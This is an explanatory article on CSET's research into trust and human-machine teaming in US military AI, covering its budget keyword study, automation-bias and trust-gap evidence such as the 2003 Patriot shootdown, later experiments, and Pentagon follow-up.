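# CSET's research on trust and human-machine teaming in military AI

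## Human-machine teaming and CSET's 2020 study of Pentagon research

Human-machine teaming is the pairing of people with AI or autonomous systems that act as partners in a task, not only as tools. A pilot can send an uncrewed aircraft ahead of a fighter jet, a staff officer can let software sift sensor data, and an army can run a supply convoy in which one crewed truck leads several driverless ones. In each case, a person has to judge when to rely on the machine. If they rely on a weak system, the unit may act on its mistakes, and if they ignore a good one, the unit loses its advantages. In 2020 and 2021, CSET researchers in Washington examined how much US military research dealt with that judgment and concluded that very little did so directly.

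The group worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. CSET opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. About two years later, a new grant agreement brought its total funding above $100 million, CSET reported.

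Margarita Konaev, first author of the studies, is a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Notre Dame who has also written on urban warfare and Russian military innovation. She was a research fellow at the time and later became deputy director of analysis. CSET's profile page, *Margarita Konaev*, now lists her among the center's alumni. Her team published a two-part study of military research spending in October 2020. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), the better-known issue brief that followed, set out what researchers knew about trust between soldiers and machines. The brief's cover and CSET's listing both give the date as February 2021, so citations that place it in 2023 are mistaken.

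The title echoes a phrase from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the Department of Defense that funds high-risk research. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), officials described a project meant to make machines work "not only as tools that facilitate human action but as trusted partners". They wanted systems that could understand speech, reach conclusions, propose explanations and respond sensibly to unforeseen events, because they argued that some kinds of operation already moved faster than unaided people could follow. The project's budget was $69 million in fiscal 2018, and DARPA requested $161 million for fiscal 2020. Konaev and her coauthors took this as the US military's general ambition, but added that the intelligent systems of 2021 were still mostly tools. The department envisioned a true teammate as one that would adapt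 to its surroundings and to the state of its human teammates, and anticipate their intentions.

### Automated, autonomous and learning systems

How much a person should trust a machine depends partly on what kind of machine it is. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones, a distinction the CSET authors later adopted. An automated system follows fixed rules without deviation. An autonomous system can devise several courses of action and choose among them to reach a goal, using stored or sensed information about itself and its situation. The board added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it often preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities.

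Machine learning adds a further complication because engineers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules, and the system makes predictions from the patterns it has picked up. Some of these systems keep changing after the military puts them into use. An operator can, at least in principle, learn once and for all how a fixed-rule system behaves, but a learned system that performs well in training conditions may not perform well in new ones. Konaev and colleagues described the machine-learning systems of their day as brittle for this reason. They also pointed out that most research on trust concerned automated systems and older expert systems, so its lessons might not transfer to machine learning.

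### Trust and calibrated trust

In the brief, trust means a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its assigned tasks. The definition is deliberately broad, so that it covers robots, virtual assistants and decision software with no visible presence. Other researchers define trust differently. In a much-cited 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See define it as an attitude about whether an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

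Trust in either sense is a state of mind, which makes it hard to measure. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, others watch whether people take its advice, and a few record brain activity or facial expressions. These measures can disagree, since a tired operator, for example, may follow a recommendation without much confidence in it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do at that time and in that setting. Researchers call too little trust a trust gap and too much trust automation bias. Because what a system can do varies, no single middle level of trust is always right, as the following invented example shows.

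Suppose an operator with a software aid has to decide whether vehicles in drone images are military or civilian. The aid is right in 90% of desert cases but only 60% of urban ones. The operator alone is right in 75% of cases in each setting. All errors are equally serious.

| How the operator uses the aid | Correct in desert | Correct in city | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 90 | 60 | 150 |
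| Never follows it | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Follows it only in the desert | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| Follows it only in the city | 75 | 60 | 135 |

An operator who always follows the aid and one who never does can both expect 150 correct answers. The same is true of any level of reliance in between, such as following the aid in a random half of all cases, provided the operator relies on it equally often in both places. Raising or lowering trust uniformly therefore doesn't improve the result here. The extra 15 correct answers come entirely from knowing where the aid works. The aid is no better in the third row than in the first, which matters for interpreting CSET's count.

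### How the budget study worked

Every year the armed services send Congress justification books, which set out what research they want to do, what it will cost and why. For *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) reviewed the fiscal 2020 books of the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA. They included only the three earliest stages of research, which the Department of Defense groups as its science and technology program: basic research into fundamentals, applied research toward a use, and advanced research that moves toward field tests.

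In the books, a large budget line called a program element contains projects, and each project contains smaller pieces of work that the authors called components. For instance, DARPA's program element for information and communications technology contains the "trusted partners" project, which includes a component on AI systems that can explain their conclusions. The authors collected 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 components.

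They then searched the descriptions for two sets of keywords. The autonomy list, which they refined by repeatedly checking it against the books, included "unmanned", "robot", "swarm" and "human-machine teaming", but also very general words such as "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive". The AI list came from earlier CSET work on identifying AI research in scientific papers, and included "machine learning", "neural network" and dozens of narrower techniques. The search marked 789 components (34 percent) as related to autonomy and 287 (12 percent) as related to AI. Because 198 were in both groups, the total was 878 distinct components.

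The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 autonomy components (2.3 percent) and 11 of the 287 AI components (3.8 percent). Because a component may belong to both groups, the number of different components that mention trust is between 18 and 29.

CSET's 2020 study gives no dollar figure for trust research, with good reason, since its totals for AI vary widely with the method used. Adding up the AI components for fiscal 2018 to 2020 yields about $5.9 billion, while the study's most inclusive method yields about $11.6 billion for the same years. The study advises readers to treat the numbers more as a sign of the Pentagon's priorities than as an account of its spending.

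### What the count can bear

The team repeated the figure of 18 in 789 that same month in Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?*, under a line about "a key gap" and without the cautions about keywords. How strong the figure is as evidence depends on what a keyword count picks up in documents of this kind.

The descriptions are short, and officials can disclose only so much in public. Small choices of wording therefore decide what counts. Four neighboring entries in DARPA's 2019 exhibit show the difficulty:

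- Explainable Artificial Intelligence was to deliver recommendations that military users could "understand and trust", so it counts.
- Assured Autonomy, a program on safety guarantees for learning systems, was to produce systems that "can be trusted". A search for the exact word misses this, while a search for the stem catches it.
- Human-Machine Symbiosis aimed at machines that work with people as "colleagues, partners, and teammates". Its own entry contains no form of the word, because "trusted partners" stands one level up, in the description of the whole project.
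- Accelerating Artificial Intelligence mentions "trustworthiness", but in connection with interviews and vetting, which has little to do with whether an operator should believe a machine.

A count of mentions also gives every mention the same weight. The Air Force had a line of research called "Human Trust and Interaction", which aimed to measure and calibrate airmen's trust in autonomous systems. CSET wanted more research of this kind, but the count weights it the same as a passing mention elsewhere.

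The denominator is even less reliable. The keywords included "algorithm" and "automatic", so the 789 components probably include plenty of work in which no operator has to trust anything. Konaev and colleagues also warned that program managers may have added AI terms to projects that had little AI in them. A more useful figure would be the share of components pairing people with machines that also study trust, but they said they could not work this out because human-machine collaboration goes by too many names for a keyword search to isolate it. That share could be a good deal higher than 2.3 percent.

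Many descriptions mention reliability, robustness, transparency or assurance, which means testing and evidence that justify confidence that a system will work as intended. The study did not count these terms as trust. A footnote to the 2021 brief describes such properties as elements of trust but not synonyms for it. The invented example illustrates the difference, since the operator went from 150 correct answers to 165 with an aid whose reliability never changed. A department could therefore spend heavily on better aids without learning anything about when people rely on them.

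But the distinction is less clear than the footnote suggests, and leaving out all assurance research removes some of the work most relevant to calibrating trust. Under Assured Autonomy, DARPA planned to build monitors that detect when a system's surroundings no longer match its training conditions. In the example, a warning light would come on when the drone left the desert for the city, and few things would do more to help. The Defense Science Board had recommended this in 2016, urging designers to let people see whether a deployed system was still operating within its competence.

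CSET used public books, so the study could not cover classified projects, which Konaev and colleagues acknowledged might be studying the same questions. The study also covered only one year's books and excluded the later stages of development, so it would not include any work on trust during prototyping and operational testing.

In addition to the count, CSET's researchers read through the programs their search had marked and judged that research on trust in human-machine teams was thin. They then showed the analysis to specialists, some of them inside the Department of Defense, who "largely agreed". The reading strengthens the finding because a person can recognize a study of trust that never uses the word. But the researchers published no tally from the reading and did not say how many specialists they asked or where any disagreed, which limits how much these checks add.

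CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* also softens the claim by offering two explanations for the low count. The first is that technology had advanced faster than research on how people work with learning systems. The second is that trust is so hard to define and measure that engineers preferred to "build trust into the system" by making it more transparent and reliable. The article grants that defense scientists were clearly committed to trustworthy AI, and cites a DARPA contest in which an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. The program's manager said the aim was to increase trust in AI, whoever won. If the second explanation is right, part of the gap exists because some work on trust went under other labels, and the missing research was mainly on the people who use the systems.

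That narrower claim seems sound. In 2016 the department's own advisers called trust "core" to the wider adoption of autonomy. Four years later the word was almost absent from public descriptions of the research meant to bring about that adoption, and mentions of trust would still be uncommon even with a generous allowance for odd wording. Officials writing for Congress evidently did not think of trust as something to request research money for. A keyword search cannot show whether research on trust was equally scarce. To find out, someone would have to read each component that put a person and a machine to work together and record whether it planned to measure what the person believed about the machine.

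## Too much trust and too little: the failures described in 2021

The case for more research on trust depends on how much harm misplaced trust does. In their 2021 brief, Konaev and colleagues gathered evidence from opinion surveys, flight simulators and a fatal accident in Iraq. Most of this evidence concerned machines that followed fixed rules. Researchers have since begun to test the same ideas on soldiers and civilians who receive advice from AI.

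### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

The brief traces a person's trust in a machine to three sources. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust machines, and it varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from experience and training.

A 2018 survey of 18,000 adults aged 16 to 64 by the polling company Ipsos found that people's disposition to trust AI varied by country and age. In China 70 percent said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States, and younger people trusted it more than older people did. Konaev and colleagues reasoned that resistance to AI will fade as the younger generation fills the ranks if its members keep their trust as they age, but that if trust declines with age, junior operators will continue to trust AI more than their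 commanders do. They also worried that in alliances such as NATO, officers from a wary country might be reluctant to use systems that their partners rely on.

These numbers deserve little weight. The authors concede in an endnote that nobody knows what the respondents had in mind, and some may have thought of Siri and others of the Terminator. An older study of attitudes toward robots found that Americans were the most positive of the groups it compared. An opinion about AI in general is also very different from confidence in one system's ability to do one task.

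The evidence on situations and learning is more useful because it concerns what people do. People under stress, or with several tasks at once, tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other signs suggest it is wrong. Skilled pilots and air traffic controllers who have worked with reliable automation are worse at spotting a malfunction when the machine is in control than when they do the job by hand. Training can help by teaching users how often a system fails, but it can also make the system so familiar that they stop watching it. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) cite road safety research on a related danger, which is that people take more risks with equipment they believe is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, drove faster and closer to the car in front.

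### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, the brief's term for too much trust, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or suggestion from the machine, often despite visible evidence against it.

Konaev and colleagues illustrated too much trust with a simulator study of 25 pilots. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation failures that came without a warning, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. When a false alert indicated an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures.

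The brief credits these results to a 1999 article by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, but that article's experiment appears to have used students. The data on pilots probably come from an earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, which tested pilots on similar scenarios in airline-style cockpits. Mosier's team tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared.

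The brief notes that the pilots may simply have been careful, despite their 100 percent error rate. The simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747, which can fly on after losing one of its four engines, so shutting one down needlessly would do little harm, while ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. However, the pilots' own answers count against this explanation. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which appears to describe the same trials, they said afterward that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

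The student experiment is less dramatic but more informative because it had a comparison group. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a version in which 80 undergraduates tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

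| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The middle row follows from Skitka's other averages.) The aid caused errors that the students would hardly ever have made alone, but they still did better with it overall. On these figures, they would have done worse with the aid only if it had failed on more than about one event in five, assuming they relied on it as heavily as before. So the error rate in trials where the machine is wrong isn't enough to decide whether people should have the machine.

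The students also underestimated the aid, which announced 94 percent of events when they put the figure at about 81 percent. They still made errors by relying on it, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. "Too much trust" is an odd description of people who thought the machine was less reliable than it was. Their mistake was to stop checking, and a course that only lowered their opinion of the aid might not have corrected that. The pilots who shut down an engine on evidence they later called insufficient showed the same gap between opinion and conduct.

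### The Patriot shootdown of April 2, 2003

The brief's main military example comes from the US invasion of Iraq. Two US Navy F/A-18 jets had finished a mission over Baghdad and were approaching an area of central Iraq where the Army had stationed Patriot batteries. The Patriot is a highly automated system for shooting down enemy missiles. Events then moved quickly:

1. The Patriot system classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile and raised a false alarm.
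2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the firing units to "bring your launchers to ready".
3. The system was in automatic engagement mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself within seconds.
4. The missile destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues found all three sources of trust in the case. The operators were fairly young and junior, which the researchers treat as disposition. The situation was frightening because Iraq had threatened chemical attacks on the advancing troops. As for learning, the crews had too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and their exercises reinforced an Army air defense culture that encouraged trust in the machine.

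The point about age is the weakest of these, because the brief has no measure of how these operators felt about machines in general. It is also hard to call the whole event a failure of trust. In the brief's account, nobody orders a shot. The director responded to a false alert by ordering the launchers made ready, which was fatal because, in this mode, ready launchers fired without a further order. An officer who doubted the alert but wanted the launchers ready just in case would have given the same order, with the same result.

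Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*), looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Army bought its software. Raytheon, the main contractor, won a contract to modernize the Patriot's software in 1985. It used the waterfall method, in which designers fix the requirements first, then build, then test. Soldiers therefore gave their views near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design.

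Ding points out that the F/A-18 shootdown was one of three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots in that war. On March 23 a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the battery. Training exercises had already revealed the system's trouble telling friend from foe, and a Defense Science Board task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. After the war the Army Research Laboratory set out to study the vigilance of Patriot operators, but it ended up warning against blaming them too much and pointed to "faulty going-in concepts" in the design.

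This is strong evidence about the Patriot in general but weaker evidence about the death on April 2. When several Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks", false paths that looked like those of ballistic missiles. Ding grants that this problem would have been hard to discover during development and that it fits a rival explanation, "normal accidents" theory, which holds that complex systems with little slack will sometimes fail in ways nobody could foresee. Of the three incidents, CSET had chosen the one that fits Ding's theory least.

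The two explanations are less opposed than they look, and both draw on the same expert. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote the phrase about uncritical trust. With a colleague, he also traced the operators' apparent failings to earlier decisions by designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders. Operators can match their trust to a system's abilities only if someone tells them where it fails. Ding notes that testers had found before the war that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. Crews also had very little time, about a minute in the Tornado case. Better-calibrated trust might have led the Army to keep the system out of automatic mode, but a crew facing a ghost track had almost no basis for overruling the system.

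### The trust gap

The brief's main evidence for a trust gap, or too little trust, is a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Its experiments showed that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though algorithms generally forecast better than people. Konaev and colleagues attributed this to disappointment. Users often expect a great deal of a new system, especially software with no physical body, and when it errs they lose more trust in it than the error warrants. Mistakes early in a mission damage trust the most.

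If the hypothetical drone operator from the previous section saw the aid fail in the city and then ignored it everywhere, the operator's correct answers would drop from 165 to 150. The operator would lose the aid's help in exactly the cases where it was most useful. Some caution after an error is sensible, but it is a mistake to assume that an aid that fails in one setting is unreliable in every setting.

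Disuse deprives a military unit of whatever the machine was supposed to provide. The brief describes Squad X, a DARPA program in which ground and air robots scout ahead of an infantry squad and AI condenses their reports onto the soldiers' handheld screens. A squad that doubts those reports will hesitate to act on them and lose the advantage in speed. The research organization RAND estimated that supply convoys in which driverless trucks follow a crewed one would expose 37 percent fewer soldiers to danger. If soldiers refuse to rely on the driverless trucks, the trucks will need crews again, and those crews will face the danger that automation was meant to spare them.

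These are projections, and the brief names no real incident in which a unit came to harm by ignoring a good system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) offer one in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and they write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correct information about the aircraft but the crew rejected it. In Ding's account, the crew misread the data. Aegis had correct altitude readings, which showed the plane climbing, but its display gave no rate of change. Sailors had to compare successive numbers in their heads or on scratch pads, and they reported that the plane was descending. An engineer on the project had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Misreading a display is different from distrusting it, so the *Vincennes* is a doubtful example of a trust gap.

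### Experiments with AI since 2021

Konaev and colleagues thought that machine learning could either raise or lower trust. People might defer even more to a sophisticated system, or they might hesitate to use one whose reasoning they can't follow. The second worry is one reason for the Pentagon's interest in explainable AI. Researchers have since put the question of trust to service members and the public.

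Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary AI systems in a war against a major power. Each officer rated nine randomly varied scenarios on a scale from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust". Officers trusted a system more when a human supervised it, when it gathered intelligence instead of killing, and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it spared civilians, protected US troops and complied with international law. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

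Lushenko presents this as a warning against assuming that troops will trust AI. But the finding is poor evidence of a trust gap, because a trust gap exists only when the system is capable, and doubting an imprecise weapon is good judgment. When he gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at US universities, they were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed most to the mission. This fits the age pattern in the Ipsos survey but can't explain it, because the cadets also differed from the officers in experience and responsibility. Neither group was a representative sample, and both only reported what they would trust.

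To observe reliance directly, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task that a junior soldier might do. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

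People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a case of a little knowledge making people overconfident. People who had done well in practice rounds changed their answers less often.

The curve shows reliance, not bias, because some of the changes were corrections. The design also limits what the experiment can show about calibration. The advice was right about half the time however it was described, which is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers. Participants got no feedback in these rounds, so they could respond to the aid's reputation but could not learn how accurate it was.

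Kahn, who had by then moved to CSET, and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's suggestion 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. Those figures include rounds with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

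Another encouraging result is that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an aid described as well tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians, yet the two groups had nearly the same average score on general trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the civilians. As with Skitka's students, general attitude was a poor predictor of who would follow a machine's wrong advice.

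The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The cadets started out much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, who were close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't account for every difference between volunteers at one American academy in 2025 and young people in nine countries in 2022, before chatbots became common.

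Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds, and conclude that correcting over-trust does not correct under-trust. The round counts cast doubt on this. The civilian figure rests on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the expected total for all easy rounds with AI advice (702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine, makes 1,560). The advice was correct in only about half of those, so a rate of 45 percent would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine.

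This experiment did not measure errors of omission. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether a cadet who had come to expect alerts would notice a threat without one.

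## The 2021 recommendations to the Department of Defense and what became of them

When CSET took up the problem of misplaced trust, defense engineers were already addressing it by designing machines that users could judge correctly. In their 2021 brief, Konaev and colleagues call this work necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that the Department of Defense also study the users. The department has since done a good deal of work that resembles their advice, though much of it began before the brief was published.

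### Building trust into the system

In the engineering approach, designers write the features that support trust into the first requirements, build them, and certify them through testing. For example, if a soldier in a partly driverless convoy needs to know what the next truck will do at an obstacle, the designers have to give that truck a way to answer what-if questions in language the soldier understands.

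Konaev and colleagues discuss six features of this kind:

- Transparency: users can see what the system is doing, what it plans and what it expects to happen.
- Explainability: the system can give reasons for its conclusions and describe its strengths and weaknesses.
- Auditability: specialists can trace the data, design and development behind it, which helps after an accident.
- Reliability: it does its job consistently.
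- Robustness: it keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack.
- Responsiveness: it adapts to its surroundings and its users.

Some of these conflict with each other or with performance. Decision trees, a simple form of AI, come with built-in explanations, but in 2021 they were generally less accurate than deep learning, whose reasoning is hard to follow. A display that shows all of a system's inner workings can be too detailed to use quickly.

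Engineering and the study of people overlap. DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, for example, covered learning methods, interfaces, and the psychology of what makes an explanation useful.

### Experiments with robot teammates

Some of the brief's doubts about engineering come from a Pentagon project on an "autonomous squad member", a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for infantry. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of this research, describes an experiment in which participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while tracking the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order. The first showed the robot's surroundings, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for its current action, the third added predictions such as its arrival time,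 and the fourth added how uncertain its information was.

Participants trusted the robot significantly more with the third display than with the first two. Adding uncertainty information lowered the ratings slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), the paper CSET cites, also reports that uncertainty information did not raise trust further in two studies.

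A good display of uncertainty should lead people to rely on the robot more when its uncertainty is low and less when it is high, rather than raise trust overall. Those changes can cancel out in an average trust rating. The extra information also didn't improve participants' understanding of the robot, which is a more informative result.

The project's last experiment introduced mistakes by the robot. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants watched soldiers and the robot cross a simulated training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread them. People who saw an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes, although their ratings slowly recovered. Hearing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent the drop in ratings.

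This is weaker evidence against transparency than it seems. Even the less transparent robot explained its actions and their expected outcomes, so the study compared two levels of explanation. Greater transparency did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, an exception that matters for intelligence software but that the CSET brief omits. People who trust a robot less after watching it fail may also be calibrating their trust well.

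The third experiment deserves more attention than CSET gave it. For *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 160 people online and analyzed results from 140, only one of whom was an active service member. Over three missions, each participant searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot that scouted ahead and reported whether each building was safe or dangerous. Putting on protective gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and restarted the mission.

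Three of the six robot versions were always right. The other three had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. In each group, one version gave only its verdict, one added a confidence level, and one added its sensor readings.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | Confidence level | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
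| Reliable | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence level | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |

With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure in the table. Konaev and colleagues report only this finding and suggest that reliability may matter more than explanation. But with the faulty robot, explanations raised the mission success rate from about 50% to more than 90%. This second finding is more relevant to the military because no system it fields is right all the time.

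The faulty robot erred in about one case in six, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right roughly 83 percent of the time. The figure is approximate because failed missions started over. People who got no explanation were right 72 percent of the time, because they ignored some good advice as well as following some bad advice. Those who heard a confidence level reached 92 percent, which means they had some idea of when to overrule the robot, as calibrated trust requires. However, each group had only 18 to 31 people.

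Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, reaches the opposite conclusion about explanations. He writes that experiments have repeatedly shown that explanations make people defer to AI without making the team more accurate. He argues that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't help a person who has no idea how to find the right answer.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the explanation changes when the machine is wrong. In Wang's simulation, the broken camera often disagreed with the other sensors, which lowered the robot's stated confidence when it was likely to be wrong. An AI that explains every answer fluently, right or wrong, gives users no such clue. Ryseff proposes putting prototypes into exercises early, so that soldiers learn how a machine behaves by working with it.

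### Systems that keep learning

That kind of practice depends on the machine behaving tomorrow much as it did today. In a 2018 article that Konaev and colleagues cite, Heather Roff and David Danks argue that this can't be assumed of a weapon that learns. People build trust by dealing with a partner repeatedly and learning what it values and how it is likely to act. If the system adapts, it may change in ways they neither expect nor understand, which makes their earlier experience a poor guide. Roff and Danks call the battlespace "a dangerous place to be figuring out the preferences and values" of such a weapon.

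An army could avoid part of the problem by freezing a system before deployment and retesting every new version. Doing so would sacrifice some of the adaptability the department wants in a true teammate, and users would still have to relearn the system after each update.

One person may also trust a system that another does not. The brief describes an Army Research Laboratory study that sorted people into four groups by personality, background and initial attitudes, then analyzed their facial expressions during simulated automated driving. The groups reacted differently, and the researchers concluded that a display designed to adjust trust might be unnecessary for some people. This is CSET's best reason for calling engineering insufficient, because designers may test a feature on one crew and find that the next responds differently.

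### What CSET asked for

The 2021 brief ends with seven directions for research:

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Operational conditions | Do laboratory findings on trust hold up in complex, real-world tasks? |
| Allied differences | How do cultural differences in trust affect the ability of allied forces to work together? |
| Transparency | Which kinds help most with calibration? For instance, is it more useful to understand a conclusion or to inspect the data and model behind it? |
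| Explainability and reliability | Do people still need explanations from a system that is reliable? |
| Workload | How does the division of tasks and decisions between people and machines change workload, and with it trust? |
| Uncertainty | Which uncertainties do users most need to understand, and how should a system communicate them? |
| Minimum standards | How reliable, robust and resilient must a system be to earn and keep trust, and how does this vary with the operator, mission, conditions and division of authority? |

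The driverless convoys described earlier keep some soldiers out of danger but increase the workload of those who remain. With fewer soldiers in the convoy, each one has more to watch and decide, which makes automation bias more likely and could make them worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

None of the recommendations sets a rule for fielding systems. Konaev and colleagues ask what the minimum standard should be, but they propose no figure and do not say that a unit should wait for one. That was honest, given how little anyone knew. It also made the advice easy to accept, since the department could fund every study on the list and still deploy any system it chose in the meantime.

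The team had been firmer four months earlier. In the second part of their October 2020 budget study, a strategic assessment, Konaev and colleagues made four requests that bear directly on trust:

- The department should spend more on multidisciplinary research into what drives trust, under operational conditions and varying stress.
- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's central AI office, should work with the services to train units thoroughly in how their AI systems can fail.
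- The department should run risk assessments and wargames on near-term AI and the dangers of human-machine interaction.
- For systems that keep learning, it should focus on traceability as a basis for assurance.

These requests reflect a worry that inexperienced troops would use immature systems in tense places. The researchers' example was using autonomous boats for deception in the South China Sea, which could accidentally escalate a crisis.

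They also made broader requests for more use of AI in logistics, joint research and safety standards with allies, and attention to safety throughout a system's life. They recommended working with companies on the safety of driverless vehicles, seeking cooperation with China and Russia on AI safety, and keeping crisis communications open. They added that researchers who advise the department should be more explicit about how uncertain progress is and should separate near-term risks from distant ones. None of these requests came with a budget figure or a deadline.

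### Research, testing and responsible-AI policy

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program closely matches the recommendation to study trust under operational conditions. Konaev and colleagues described a plan in which instructor pilots would monitor an AI as it learned air-to-air combat, and the scenarios would become harder as the pilots came to trust it. DARPA also had pilots fly in a jet trainer whose sensors recorded their physical responses, to help gauge whether they trusted the AI. The program then moved its software into a modified F-16.

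In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). A secretary's flight can persuade others that a system is safe, but the sensor data from ordinary pilots are more useful for calibrating trust.

Judging by name, the closest match to CSET's advice is the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the department's research office set up with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in 2023. Determining whether trust research as a whole received more money would still require a new study of later budget books.

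Policy also moved toward CSET's recommendations. The department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI made "warfighter trust" one of its main tenets and linked it to training, testing and feedback from users. In section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress called for a team to assess AI models and develop a standard assessment framework. The framework was still unfinished when, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways urged the department to fund more testing in the meantime.

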